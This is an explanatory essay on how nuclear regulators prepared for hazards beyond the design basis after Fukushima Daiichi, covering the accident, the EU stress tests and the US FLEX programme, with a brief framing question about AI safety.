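# Preparing for nuclear hazards outside the design basis after Fukushima, and whether the approach suits AI

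## What the design basis is, and how Fukushima exceeded it

The design basis of a nuclear power plant is the set of accidents and natural hazards that its safety equipment must withstand. A typical set includes a broken cooling pipe, an earthquake of a certain strength and a flood of a certain height. An event more severe or less likely than those in the set is a beyond-design-basis event.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami 14 to 15 m high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's north-eastern coast, whose seawalls could hold back 5.5 m. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people left their homes because of the radioactive release, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). Regulators then had to decide how plants should prepare for events outside the design basis. Some measured how much each plant could withstand before it failed.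 Some told operators to prepare for a loss of power and cooling, whatever the cause. France and Japan required hardened equipment built into the plant. There is also a long-standing argument for regulating only credible risks that are worth the cost of reducing.

AI developers face a similar problem, since nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI system might fail. Whether nuclear safety methods would work for AI depends a good deal on what kind of surprise Fukushima was.

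### How engineers draw up a design basis

In US law, a nuclear plant's design bases are the information that identifies what each part must do, and the values designers use as limits in designing it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.2 Definitions*, those values may come from accepted engineering practice or from analysis of the effects of a postulated accident.

The work starts from a list of such accidents. Each has an initiating event, the failure or outside event that starts it, such as a break in a coolant pipe. For large water-cooled reactors, the US list has traditionally come from a chapter of the manual that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use to review applications. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposal, gives the pipe break as its example. For that accident, the applicant has to show by calculation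 that the emergency cooling system is adequate. The proposal would also write formal definitions of design basis and beyond-design-basis events into the rules.

Designers also need a magnitude for each natural hazard at the site, such as the amount of ground motion, wind or water. The NRC has separate guides for earthquakes, tornadoes and hurricanes. Designers of older plants relied mostly on the historical record. In the 1960s and 1970s, according to the IAEA, the usual international method was to take the largest earthquake on record in the region, increase it to make up for the shortness of the record, and assume that it would happen at the nearest possible point to the site.

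The list of design basis events determines which equipment must meet stricter standards of quality assurance and environmental testing. US rules apply these standards to "safety-related" equipment, which operators rely on during and after a design basis event to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to limit the radiation dose to people outside. If the list omits deep water in a basement, nobody has to show that any pump or switchboard can work in it.

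Analysts deliberately make their calculations conservative. When they estimate a radioactive release, for instance, they assume that a substantial amount of material has already escaped from the fuel, replace many physical processes with bounding assumptions, and give credit only to safety-related features. Designers also duplicate equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 50 App A* requires on-site power supplies, including batteries, to do their job even after a single failure, and requires two physically independent circuits to connect the plant to the grid. Duplication protects the plant if one generator will not start, but it helps much less against a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards together, unless the designers anticipated that cause and kept the duplicates apart.

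### Safety functions and layers of defence

All this equipment serves three safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, cooling the fuel, and containing radioactive material. Cooling has to continue after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps producing heat in the fuel. That heat must go to the sea, a river, a lake or the air, which engineers call the ultimate heat sink. Fukushima Daiichi used pumps on the shoreline to transfer its heat to the Pacific.

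Different safety functions failed in the three best-known reactor accidents. Three Mile Island in 1979 lost cooling, but its containment prevented a release. Chernobyl in 1986 lost control of the chain reaction and had no containment vessel. Fukushima Daiichi kept control of the chain reaction but lost both cooling and containment.

Most cooling systems need alternating current (AC), so a plant has emergency diesel generators in case the grid fails. If the grid and the diesels both fail, the plant is in station blackout. Batteries then supply direct current (DC) for instruments, valves and controls, and some cooling systems can run on the reactor's own steam. The IAEA says plants can last 4 to 72 hours like this, depending mainly on how soon their designers expected power to return. Fukushima Daiichi had batteries for eight hours.

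Designers arrange these protections in layers, a principle called defence in depth. The IAEA's standards at the time of the accident had five levels. Sound design and construction should prevent faults; control systems should catch the faults that still happen; safety systems should manage the accidents in the design basis; severe-accident measures should limit the damage if the design basis is exceeded; and emergency services should protect the public if radioactive material gets out. The scheme depends on the levels being independent, because a single cause that affects several at once leaves much less protection than five separate levels would provide.

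A cliff-edge effect occurs when a small increase in a hazard causes a large jump in damage. Flooding is a clear example, because a switchboard works with water just below it but fails if the water rises a few centimetres. Earthquake shaking did not have this effect at Fukushima Daiichi. The shaking on 11 March was significantly stronger than the designers had estimated, yet investigators found no sign that it had notably damaged safety equipment. Japanese practice had built in large margins against earthquakes but nothing comparable against flooding.

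### What US regulators had added before 2011

Before Fukushima, the NRC had already imposed requirements for several events outside the design basis, usually after experience drew attention to them.

One such event is a reactor failing to shut down automatically when it should. Control rods normally drop or are driven into the core within seconds, which engineers call a scram. In 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods in a reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama failed to go in fully when operators tried to shut the reactor down. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown at Salem in New Jersey failed twice within a few days because breakers stuck, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. In 1984, the NRC adopted *§ 50.62 Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

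The blackout rule followed in 1988 as the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.63 Loss of all alternating current power*. It responded less to a single incident than to an accumulated record of grid failures and unreliable diesels, and to risk studies that identified blackout as a prominent route to core damage. Each plant must withstand and recover from a blackout of specified duration, and must demonstrate this with a coping analysis, according to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Loss of All Alternating Current Power*. A plant may also use an alternative source of AC power, which by legal definition must have minimal potential to fail from the same cause as the grid or the diesels. The rule therefore took account of common-cause failure, but it assumed that power would return within the specified duration and did not provide for a site that lost AC power for a week.

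In response to the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants in February 2002 to prepare to maintain or restore cooling and containment after explosions or fire had destroyed large areas of the site. It made this a permanent regulation in 2009. The requirement specified the damage but not what had caused the explosion, so it was the closest thing in US regulation at the time to a safeguard designed around lost functions. Plants wrote special guidelines to meet it, and after Fukushima the agency's task force recommended strengthening those guidelines and integrating them with the other emergency procedures (NRC, 2019).

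The NRC treats these additions less strictly than the design basis itself. In its 2026 proposal, it justifies this by saying that experience with blackouts and shutdown failures has shown the lighter treatment to be adequate. That may be true for those events, but the method covers only problems that have already come to light.

Japan had done less. In 1992 its trade ministry asked operators to prepare for accidents worse than those their plants were designed for, but compliance was voluntary and the results were limited. In 2007 an IAEA review mission noted that Japan had no legal regulations for beyond-design-basis accidents because officials considered preventive measures sufficient. The mission's suggestions led to no further action. After the accident, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament found that the regulator had known of the American order on large-area damage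 but had not passed it on to operators. It thought the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed the order on and TEPCO, the plant's owner, had acted on it.

### The accident

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running at full power and shut down automatically. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for inspection and maintenance. The shaking damaged the switchyard and power lines, so the site lost grid power. The emergency diesels started in all six units, and up to this point the plant had responded as designed.

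The first tsunami wave, 4 to 5 m high, arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawalls held it back. A wave of 14 to 15 m followed about ten minutes later. It flooded the seawater pumps, which stood in the open on the shore, so the plant could no longer transfer heat to the sea, its ultimate heat sink. Most of the diesel generators also depended on that seawater for cooling. The water then entered the reactor and turbine buildings and wrecked electrical equipment on the ground floor and below.

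Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency diesel generators, and only one, at unit 6, kept running. Three of the 13 were air-cooled and did not need seawater, which is the sort of diversity that defence in depth calls for. Two of those three seem to have come through the flood undamaged, but they could not supply power because their switchgear was in a basement that flooded.

Units 1 to 5 were now in station blackout. In units 1, 2 and 4 the flood also reached the batteries or their connections, and within 10 to 15 minutes the control rooms lost their instruments. TEPCO's accident procedures had assumed that DC power would always be available and that AC power would soon return, so operators at these units had no instructions for losing both.

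The three reactors that had been running failed in the order 1, 3, 2. The order depended on how long each one's last cooling system happened to keep working. The times below are the IAEA's estimates, counted from the tsunami.

| Unit | What cooled the core after the tsunami | Cooling lost | Core damage or melting began | Radioactive release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | At once | 4–5 hours | First signs at 12 hours, large release at 23 |
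| 3 | Steam-driven pumps, controlled from batteries | About 35 hours | About 43 hours | Large releases from about 47 hours |
| 2 | A steam-driven pump, without any control power | About 68 hours | About 76 hours | From about 89 hours |

Unit 1 was partly unlucky in its timing. It had an isolation condenser, which condenses the reactor's steam in tubes submerged in a tank of water and returns the water by gravity. Operators had been switching it on and off to avoid cooling the reactor vessel too fast, as their procedures required, and they had just closed a valve when the tsunami hit. When some valve indicators lit up again about two and a half hours later, they opened the valve, but the condenser did not work. Other valves, inside the containment, had probably shut automatically, because they were designed to close when control power was lost. That design helps contain a leak, but it is dangerous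 when the reactor's only remaining cooling runs through the same pipe.

At unit 2 the pump ran for about 68 hours with nobody able to control it, although it was specified to run for only four. Unit 3's operators still had batteries and made them last longer by switching off nonessential equipment. One steam-driven pump ran for more than 20 hours. A second then ran for about 14 hours, until the operators shut it down because they feared its turbine would fail and leak radioactive steam. They planned to switch to a low-pressure pump, but the valves needed to lower the reactor's pressure would not open. At all three units, low-pressure pumps and fire engines could not get water in until the pressure fell, and lowering it required power that the plant had lost.

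The hot fuel cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which leaked from the containments into the reactor buildings. Unit 1's building exploded on 12 March, unit 3's on 14 March and unit 4's early on 15 March. The plant had batteries for eight hours, but grid power took nine days to return to units 1 and 2 and more than fourteen to return to units 3 and 4. Units 5 and 6 survived because unit 6 had one working diesel generator, which also powered unit 5 through a cable link that TEPCO had installed nearly a decade earlier for this kind of accident.

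### Was the tsunami an unidentified hazard?

Fukushima's designers included a tsunami in the design basis from the start, but they underestimated its height. The tsunami was therefore not an unidentified hazard, which is a way of causing harm that nobody has yet described.

The original design-basis tsunami height was 3.1 m above sea level. It came from the wave that the 1960 Chilean earthquake sent to the nearby port of Onahama. There were no records of tsunamis at the site or of earthquakes in the part of the Japan Trench directly offshore, and the designers took this absence as support for the low figure. Later reassessments used a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. This method also assumed that the trench off Fukushima would produce no tsunami. Using it with newer seabed data, TEPCO arrived at 6.1 m in 2009 and raised the motors of some pumps.

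By then TEPCO had already estimated a much higher wave. In 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, had proposed a model in which a large earthquake could occur in the trench off Fukushima as well. TEPCO applied the model in 2008 to an earthquake of magnitude 8.3 and calculated a wave of around 15 m, high enough to flood the main buildings. The tsunami that flooded them in 2011 was about that high.

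Geologists also had older evidence. In 869 the Jogan earthquake sent a tsunami across the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, and geologists had traced its sand several kilometres inland. A geologist on an official panel reviewing the plant's earthquake safety raised this evidence in 2009. TEPCO had itself used a model of the Jogan earthquake to calculate a tsunami height of roughly 9 m.

Japan's parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The government's investigation committee also faulted TEPCO and the regulator for their tsunami preparations. The IAEA's mission to Japan after the accident found that planners had considered tsunamis both in choosing the site and in designing the plant, but that the defences in depth against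 them were insufficient.

TEPCO's defenders correctly reply that the higher estimates were in dispute. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible. TEPCO and the regulator agreed that the 15 m result needed more study. TEPCO and other utilities asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the underlying models, and that review was unfinished when the tsunami struck.

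The doubts about magnitude 9 are a weaker excuse than they seem, because the trial calculation produced a 15 m tsunami from an earthquake of magnitude 8.3. Everyone accepted that earthquakes of magnitude 8 could happen somewhere along the Japan Trench. The dispute was over whether one could happen in the stretch opposite the plant, where the written record had none. But that record was short, and very large earthquakes had already struck similar plate boundaries in Chile, Alaska and Sumatra. It was reasonable to call the 15 m figure uncertain, but there was never a good reason to ignore it while the engineers deliberated.

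A company might understandably hesitate to build a 15 m seawall on the basis of a contested model, but the uncertainty was a weaker reason not to install watertight doors or move a switchboard upstairs. Those measures would presumably have cost a small fraction as much, and TEPCO had reasons to want them that did not depend on the model. In 1991 a corroded pipe at unit 1 leaked water into the room with the emergency power system. A storm surge flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 flooded seawater pumps at a plant near Madras. TEPCO took no interim measures against the higher estimate, and the regulator did not ask for any.

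The few metres between the two calculations mattered because the ground around units 1 to 4 was about 10 m above the sea. A 9 m wave, like the one from the Jogan model, would have disabled the seawater pumps but probably spared most of the equipment in the buildings. The 14 m wave that hit the plant disabled the generators, switchgear and most of the batteries.

### Three kinds of unlisted hazard

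An unlisted hazard is any hazard left out of the design basis, whether or not anyone had described it. Unlisted hazards do not all call for the same remedy.

The simplest case outside the design basis is a known hazard larger than the design allows for. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima and the storm surge at Le Blayais are both examples. Better estimates and wider margins can deal with such a hazard, provided somebody acts on the estimates.

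A plant can also face a combination of known hazards that its designers considered only one at a time, and this happened at Fukushima too. The designers had supplied diesels in case the plant lost the grid and a wall in case of a tsunami. They had no scenario in which one earthquake cut the grid and caused a tsunami that flooded the diesels, at several reactors at once, while damaged roads delayed outside help. TEPCO's accident guidelines did not cover trouble at more than one reactor, which the IAEA notes was typical of international practice. A taller wall would have prevented this accident, but it would not have given the operators a plan for losing everything at once from some other cause.

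Fukushima offers few examples of an unidentified hazard in the strict sense, meaning a mechanism that nobody had described. The closest is the explosion at unit 4, whose reactor had no fuel in it. The staff thought the hydrogen must have come from overheated spent fuel in the unit's storage pool, and responders used helicopters and water cannon partly because they were worried about the pools. Later inspection showed that the fuel had been under water all along. The hydrogen had come from unit 3 through a shared ventilation system. The route was a surprise, but engineers had understood the danger of hydrogen for decades and had filled the containments with nitrogen because of it.

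The hazard at Fukushima was known, but its size was underestimated, and a combination of events that nobody had planned for made the accident much worse. The accident is strong evidence that a design basis can be wrong about known hazards, but only indirect evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of.

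## The case for measuring how far a plant can be pushed: the EU stress tests

TEPCO and its regulator spent the three years before the accident considering whether a 15 m wave could really come. After the accident, European governments had their operators determine how high the water would have to rise before a plant failed, and what would fail first. Engineers can work this out from drawings and a walk round the site, without knowing how often such a flood occurs. If the breaking point is low, or cheap to raise, the operator can raise it even if nobody has predicted a flood that high.

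On 24–25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, the European Council of EU heads of government called for the stress tests, a comprehensive assessment of every nuclear plant in the EU. It gave the job to the European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG). The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) wrote the first draft of the method. According to *Nuclear Stress Tests*, a guide EUbusiness published in May 2011, the aim was to find out whether the margins used in licensing were large enough for unexpected events.

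European regulators could not dismiss such events as too rare to matter. Good practice is to design a plant for a hazard so severe that the chance of a worse one is about 1 in 10,000 per year. Over forty years, the chance at one site is 0.4%. But the EU had 58 sites with working reactors, according to the European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012). If the sites are independent and every estimate is exactly right, the chance that at least one of them will see a flood above its design level within forty years is about 21%. Earthquakes add a similar chance, and Fukushima showed that the estimates are not exactly right.

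### What operators had to work out

ENSREG published its specification in May 2011. Belgium's regulator, FANC, issued a national version a few days later. *Belgian stress tests specifications* (2011) follows the European text closely but adds terrorist attacks and industrial accidents. It defines a stress test as a targeted reassessment of safety margins in light of Fukushima.

Ordinary licensing assumes an accident and a single further failure. The most important rule of the stress tests was that operators had to assume their lines of defence failed one after another, and continue the analysis until the fuel was damaged. Engineers call this approach deterministic because probability plays no part in deciding what to analyse.

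The other ground rules dealt with things that had gone wrong in Japan. Operators had to analyse the plant as it stood on 30 June 2011, in the worst operating state that its licence allowed. They had to assume that all reactors and fuel stores on a site were affected at the same time wherever a single cause could affect them all, an assumption missing from TEPCO's guidelines. They also had to assume that heavy equipment could not reach the site for 72 hours, and that light portable equipment could arrive only after 24 hours.

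The stress tests had three parts. One covered initiating events, for which operators looked at earthquakes, floods and extreme weather. They reported the size of event the plant was designed for, how they had chosen it, and whether the plant still met that requirement. They then had to consider larger events. For an earthquake, they had to state the range of shaking above which serious fuel damage became unavoidable, and the range the containment could survive. They also had to consider whether an earthquake could cause a flood, for instance by breaking a dam upstream. For a flood, they had to name the buildings and equipment the water would reach first.

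The part on lost safety functions ignored the cause altogether. Operators took away power and cooling in steps:

1. The grid fails for several days, and the emergency generators run on the fuel stored at the site.
2. The ordinary emergency generators fail too, which leaves any backup source of a different type, such as a gas turbine.
3. That source also fails, so the plant has only its batteries and whatever runs on steam, gravity or stored pressure.
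4. Separately, the plant loses its main ultimate heat sink, and then any alternative one.
5. The plant loses its main heat sink and all AC power at the same time.

For each assumed loss of the generators or a heat sink, operators had to state how many hours the plant would last without outside help. They also had to say what equipment might arrive in time, how long it would take to connect, and whether enough people on site knew how to do it.

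For the remaining part, severe accident management, operators assumed that cooling had failed. They described what staff could do before and after the fuel was damaged, and after it had melted through the reactor vessel. They had to allow for wrecked roads, high radiation, failed instruments and an unusable control room, and to check whether hydrogen could collect in buildings outside the containment, as it did at Fukushima.

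### How cliff-edge analysis works

The specification's two examples of a cliff edge are water overtopping a dike and batteries running out during a blackout. So a plant can reach a cliff edge at a certain size of hazard, such as a height of water, or after a certain length of time.

For a flood, the analyst raises the water in steps and lists at each step what stops working and which safety functions remain. A cliff edge is a point where a small rise disables a lot of equipment at once. Earthquakes are harder to analyze because shaking does not reach equipment in order of height. Engineers instead estimate each component's fragility, meaning its probability of failing at a given level of shaking. They usually express the shaking as peak ground acceleration, in fractions of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. To get through an earthquake, a plant needs at least one complete chain of equipment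 that can shut it down and cool it, so the plant can withstand roughly as much shaking as the weakest part of its strongest chain.

Fukushima Daiichi is a good example because the IAEA's account contains the figures an operator would have had to report. These are the steps for units 1 to 4, whose buildings stood about 10 m above the sea.

| Water level | What the plant loses | What it has left |
| --- | --- | --- |
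| Up to about 6 m | Nothing, if the design works as intended | Sea cooling, grid, all diesels |
| About 6 to 10 m | Seawater pumps, and with them the sea as heat sink and most of the diesels | Air-cooled diesels, switchgear, batteries, steam-driven pumps |
| Above 10 m | Switchgear, so also the output of the air-cooled diesels, and most of the batteries | Steam-driven pumps, for as long as they happen to run |

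The plant had almost no margin before it lost the sea as a heat sink, and about 4 m before it lost nearly everything. The time margin was just as poor. The batteries would last only eight hours, and the stress test rules would have required operators to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours.

The best argument for the method is that TEPCO could have drawn up that table in 2009 without deciding whether a magnitude 8 earthquake could happen off Fukushima, and the bottom row would have shown why cheap protection for the switchgear was worth having.

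However, the same margin in metres can provide much more safety at one site than at another. Suppose that at one site a flood ten times rarer than the design flood is only half a metre higher. A margin of one metre there covers floods a hundred times rarer. At a site where the flood ten times rarer is three metres higher, the same margin covers floods only about twice as rare. To compare the two sites, an analyst needs the frequency estimates that the method was supposed to do without. The operator can still use the margin to find the plant's weak point, but a government can't easily use it to decide which plants are safest.

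### Three rounds of checking

Operators had from June to 31 October 2011 to assess their own plants. National regulators then reviewed the results, added their own requirements, and sent national reports to the Commission by the end of the year. Teams of European reviewers checked those reports between January and April 2012.

Seventeen countries took part: the fourteen EU members with operating plants, Switzerland, Ukraine, and Lithuania, which was dismantling its plant. The Commission counted 132 operating reactors in the EU, 13 that closed during the exercise, 15 in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland, for a total of 165.

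The peer review lasted four months. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries sent over 2,000 written questions to the national regulators, according to ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012). In February the reviewers met in Luxembourg for two weeks, in three groups of about 23 people, one for each part of the specification. Each country presented its report to all three groups. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited a plant they had chosen. Reviewers could not join the team for their own country. The Commission reports that the teams visited 23 sites, so for most plants the reviewers relied on documents, and often on a national summary. Countries with many reactors tended to report by type of reactor, with the details in the operators' own reports.

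### How long European plants would last

The stress tests worked as intended for the loss of safety functions. Every country analysed station blackout and loss of the heat sink, and the reviewers could collect figures for how long plants could cope. Station blackout was the limiting case for most reactors. The times in the table assume that nobody intervenes. The reactor times run until the fuel exceeds its safe temperature and the first damage may appear, and the fuel pool times run until the water no longer covers the fuel.

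| Reactor or store | Time in a station blackout without countermeasures |
| --- | --- |
| Some boiling water reactors, the type used at Fukushima | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactor at power | About 1 to 4 hours |
| Pressurised water reactor opened for refuelling a few days after shutdown | About 1 to 3 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactor | About 10 hours |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactor | More than 10 hours |
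| Fuel pool just after it has received a whole core | About 7 to 9 hours |

The Commission found four reactors, in two countries, where operators would have less than an hour to restore the safety functions after losing all power or the heat sink. It recommended that every plant be able to last more than an hour in those conditions without human intervention.

The plants' prospects are better than these figures suggest, because plants have countermeasures. A pressurised water reactor makes its steam in separate vessels called steam generators, and keeping those filled with a diesel-driven pump extends the time beyond 72 hours. ENSREG put the limit at 8 to 10 days with the fire-water pumps. Batteries were typically designed to last 1 to 3 hours, though tests at some plants gave 6 to 9, and some operators expected to reach 20 by switching off less important equipment.

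The times cannot be used to rank the plants, because most operators calculated conservatively but not equally so. The reviewers noted that real times might be considerably longer. Countries also defined terms differently. Some counted a blackout as the loss of all AC power, and others only as the loss of the supplies that protect against design basis accidents. Some treated a nearby lake as an alternative heat sink, and others counted the release of steam into the air.

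I think the small findings were worth more than the totals.

These findings came from following a blackout through the building step by step. Some valves close automatically when they lose control power, as those of the isolation condenser at Fukushima's unit 1 probably did. Some rooms have electrically operated turnstiles or locks, so a power failure could keep staff from reaching valves they would have to turn by hand. Some operators kept their mobile equipment and fire engines in buildings that might collapse in an earthquake. All of these problems are cheap to fix once noticed.

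The 72-hour limit is harder to defend. ENSREG did not ask for analysis beyond it, although Fukushima was without grid power for far longer. In *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, a study commissioned by Greenpeace, Wenisch and Becker (2012) objected that even improvements covering more than 72 hours might not be enough if an earthquake or flood wrecked the roads.

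### Margins that nobody calculated

The part on natural hazards went much less well. The peer reviewers found that most countries described the design basis for earthquakes and floods adequately, but very few looked for cliff edges in the way ENSREG had asked. Nearly half the countries had neither a seismic margin assessment nor a probabilistic study of earthquakes, and referred instead to margins that such plants generally have. The reviewers agreed that seismic margins exist, but noted that this view often rested on engineering judgement. They added that where a country merely claimed a margin, there was no information for working out improvements.

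ENSREG explicitly instructed operators to assess what would fail as floodwater rose step by step above the design level. Only a few countries did so. Many others left out floods above the design level, arguing that they were extremely unlikely.

This is a serious failure, because the specification required operators to disregard probability. TEPCO used similar reasoning when it left the trench off Fukushima out of its calculations. The reviewers accepted such reasoning where the local geography makes a higher flood practically impossible, which is fair for a plant on high ground well away from water. But "extremely unlikely" is a weaker claim than "physically impossible", and it depends on the same estimates that the exercise was supposed to test.

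The assessments of extreme weather were the weakest. Some countries relied on recent weather records, which the reviewers considered less demanding than good practice, and there was little sign that anyone had assessed margins.

The reviewers blamed the short timetable and the lack of an agreed method, and noted that regulators do not generally require margins beyond the design basis. These are reasonable excuses for a first attempt, but the same people did what ENSREG had asked on the loss of power and cooling, under the same timetable. This is probably because an operator told to assume a blackout cannot reply that it will not happen, whereas an operator asked about a higher flood can, and many did.

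Countries that did the flood analysis properly found useful improvements. Some that skipped it and just thought about the problem also found useful improvements, such as raising the openings into protected rooms or buying temporary flood barriers. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from making engineers examine the problem, and that calculating a precise margin matters less.

### The critics and the regulators' answers

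Critics objected to the exercise before it began. The European Council had asked for a comprehensive assessment, and ENSREG produced a targeted one. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complained in spring 2011 that WENRA's draft left out most events that could lead to a situation like Fukushima, including fires and all other events that start inside a plant. *EU-Stresstest* (Pistner, 2015), a presentation for Germany's Öko-Institut, still listed internal events and safety culture as missing.

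Wenisch and Becker made the fullest case, arguing that the tests assumed all equipment was in place and free of faults, when operating experience shows otherwise. The 30 reactors in their review had an average age of 28 years, and the tests covered neither ageing nor weaknesses in the original design. They gave the example of the Czech national report, which analysed a blackout assuming that no earthquake, fire or flood had happened immediately before or after it.

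The regulators answered that other procedures deal with these matters. Licensing had already covered how the safety systems perform, and the stress tests examined what happens after those systems are lost. ENSREG acknowledged that the exercise could not replace national regulators' more detailed work, and it praised the safety reviews that European plants undergo about every ten years. The answer is partly fair, since nobody could have re-examined every pipe in 165 reactors within a year.

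The Czech example remains a problem, though. Assuming a blackout regardless of its cause lets an analysis cover causes nobody has thought of, but the analysis can then miss whatever else the cause would have broken. A steam-driven pump may cool a reactor for a day if only the power fails, but an earthquake strong enough to black out the site may also crack an old pipe that the pump depends on. The specification did tell operators to consider probable damage from the initiating event. However, ENSREG treated combinations of a blackout with additional failures as outside the scope of that part of the tests, and the reviewers raised them only in discussion.

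Another complaint was that the specification set no threshold below which a plant would fail. Günther Oettinger, then the EU's energy commissioner, had said that the tests should serve as a basis even for shutting down unsafe plants, but the specification left any action to national authorities. National regulators concluded that no plant in Europe had to close for technical reasons. The European Commission reported this conclusion and said that the Commission had no power to make such a judgement itself.

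A pass mark would also have had drawbacks. Operators wrote the first assessment of their own plants, and with closure at stake they would have had a strong reason to find generous margins. The tests were meant to uncover weak points, which relied on people admitting to them. Without a pass mark, though, the public learned a great deal about what to improve but rather little about which plants were acceptable.

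Critics also doubted the independence of the reviewers, most of whom came from national nuclear regulators. ENSREG invited experts from countries without nuclear plants, published the national reports in English and, as its chief safeguard, barred reviewers from assessing their own country. That rule does not address a shared professional outlook. Still, the reviewers criticised most of the participating countries for their work on margins, which one would not expect from a group protecting its members.

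National regulators refused to include a specific test for terrorism, World Nuclear News reported in *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'*. Governments assigned security to a separate group, which did not examine individual plants. Wenisch and Becker replied that an aircraft can also hit a reactor by accident. The Commission said the work on blackout and lost cooling had covered the effects of a crash to a considerable extent, but conceded that neither group had answered all the relevant questions. Belgium's regulator went further and asked its operators about aircraft impacts, explosive gas and attacks on computer systems.

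### Recommendations, costs and changes to the plants

The peer review board issued four main conclusions for Europe as a whole in April 2012:

- WENRA should write guidance on assessing natural hazards, margins and cliff edges.
- Operators and regulators should reassess natural hazards at least every ten years.
- National regulators should consider urgent action on known measures to protect the containment, such as preventing hydrogen explosions and excess pressure.
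- National regulators should consider measures against extreme natural hazards, such as bunkered equipment, protected mobile equipment, secure emergency centres and rescue teams.

The wording on containment was mild, given that governments had agreed on such measures after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the Commission found that many plants still lacked them.

The Commission concluded that practically every plant needed improvements. It estimated that these would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and €10 billion to €25 billion for the EU's 132 reactors. It extrapolated these rough figures from estimates by the French regulator. Multiplying the range per reactor by 132 gives about €4 billion to €26 billion, so the Commission evidently expected few reactors to need only about €30 million of work.

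ENSREG agreed on an action plan in July 2012, and each country then drew up its own, with a timetable. Mobile equipment was the most common purchase, especially diesel generators. Seven countries had it by October 2012, and most of the others planned to. Operators also worked on longer battery life, connection points for outside pumps, larger stocks of fuel and water, and new heat sinks such as wells and cooling towers. Mühleberg in Switzerland and Krško in Slovenia planned a second, independent source of cooling water. France went furthest with fixed equipment, through a "hardened core" built to survive events well beyond the design basis.

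The Commission wanted countries to finish the vast majority of improvements by 2015, which was optimistic. Countries normally report their progress to ENSREG every two years, and ENSREG lists a status report from 2023. Some countries have gone through several rounds of review and planning.

### What became permanent

In response to the request for guidance, WENRA added natural hazards in 2014 to its reference levels, the common requirements that its members undertake to put into national rules. These set a common target for the design basis of no more than 1 chance in 10,000 per year, with a minimum of 0.1 *g* for earthquakes, and require operators to look beyond the design basis for cliff edges. This partly repairs the weakest part of the 2011 exercise, its very uneven starting points. Wenisch and Becker reported that France had based its design earthquake on a return period of 500 years,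 and Germany on one of 100,000.

The stress tests also spread beyond the EU. Armenia, Belarus and Türkiye carried out their own on the European model, and ENSREG can arrange peer reviews for countries outside the EU. Its 2026 list of non-EU countries also includes Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. Ukraine put the findings from its tests into a modernisation programme and bought mobile equipment. Japan and a group of Latin American regulators used parts of the specification, while Russia reassessed its plants using its own method.

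In July 2014 the EU amended its Nuclear Safety Directive, the law that sets common principles for national regulators. The amended directive requires a safety review of each plant at least every ten years. It also sets the aim of preventing accidents and avoiding large or early radioactive releases. This aim applies in full to new plants and serves as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements at old ones. The directive did not give the EU power to close a plant.

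The amendment also requires the member states to choose a topic at least every six years, assess their own plants on it and let the other states examine the results. The first of these topical peer reviews began in 2017 and covered ageing management, and the next covered fire protection. Critics had complained in 2011 and 2012 that the stress tests left out both topics.

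## The case for planning around lost functions instead of named hazards: the US FLEX programme

American regulators and nuclear companies based the FLEX programme on the kind of assumption that worked best in the European stress tests. They assumed that every reactor on a site had lost its AC power and normal access to its ultimate heat sink, whatever the cause. Each operator then had to plan how to keep the fuel cool for as long as the power stayed off.

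FLEX is short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Engineers work from NEI 12-06, the *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012) by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association.

### Why leave the cause open?

NEI argues that even if forecasts of earthquakes and floods are improving, some chance of an event worse than the design basis will always remain, and nobody can put an upper limit on how bad it might be. A plant therefore can't prepare for each such event separately. But these events tend to endanger a reactor in the same few ways, and NEI judged that losing power and losing the heat sink matter most. An operator who can bring in water and electricity from elsewhere after losing both is better prepared for a flood, an ice storm or a cause that nobody has described. NEI's starting conditions for the plan include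 the sentence "No specific initiating event is used."

A later edition of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2016) adds that operators may use the strategies regardless of what brought the plant into that condition.

American reactor operators already worked this way on a smaller scale. After operators at Three Mile Island misread what was happening to their reactor, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms, such as a falling water level, so that operators could respond correctly before they had diagnosed the accident. NEI presents FLEX as an extension of the same idea.

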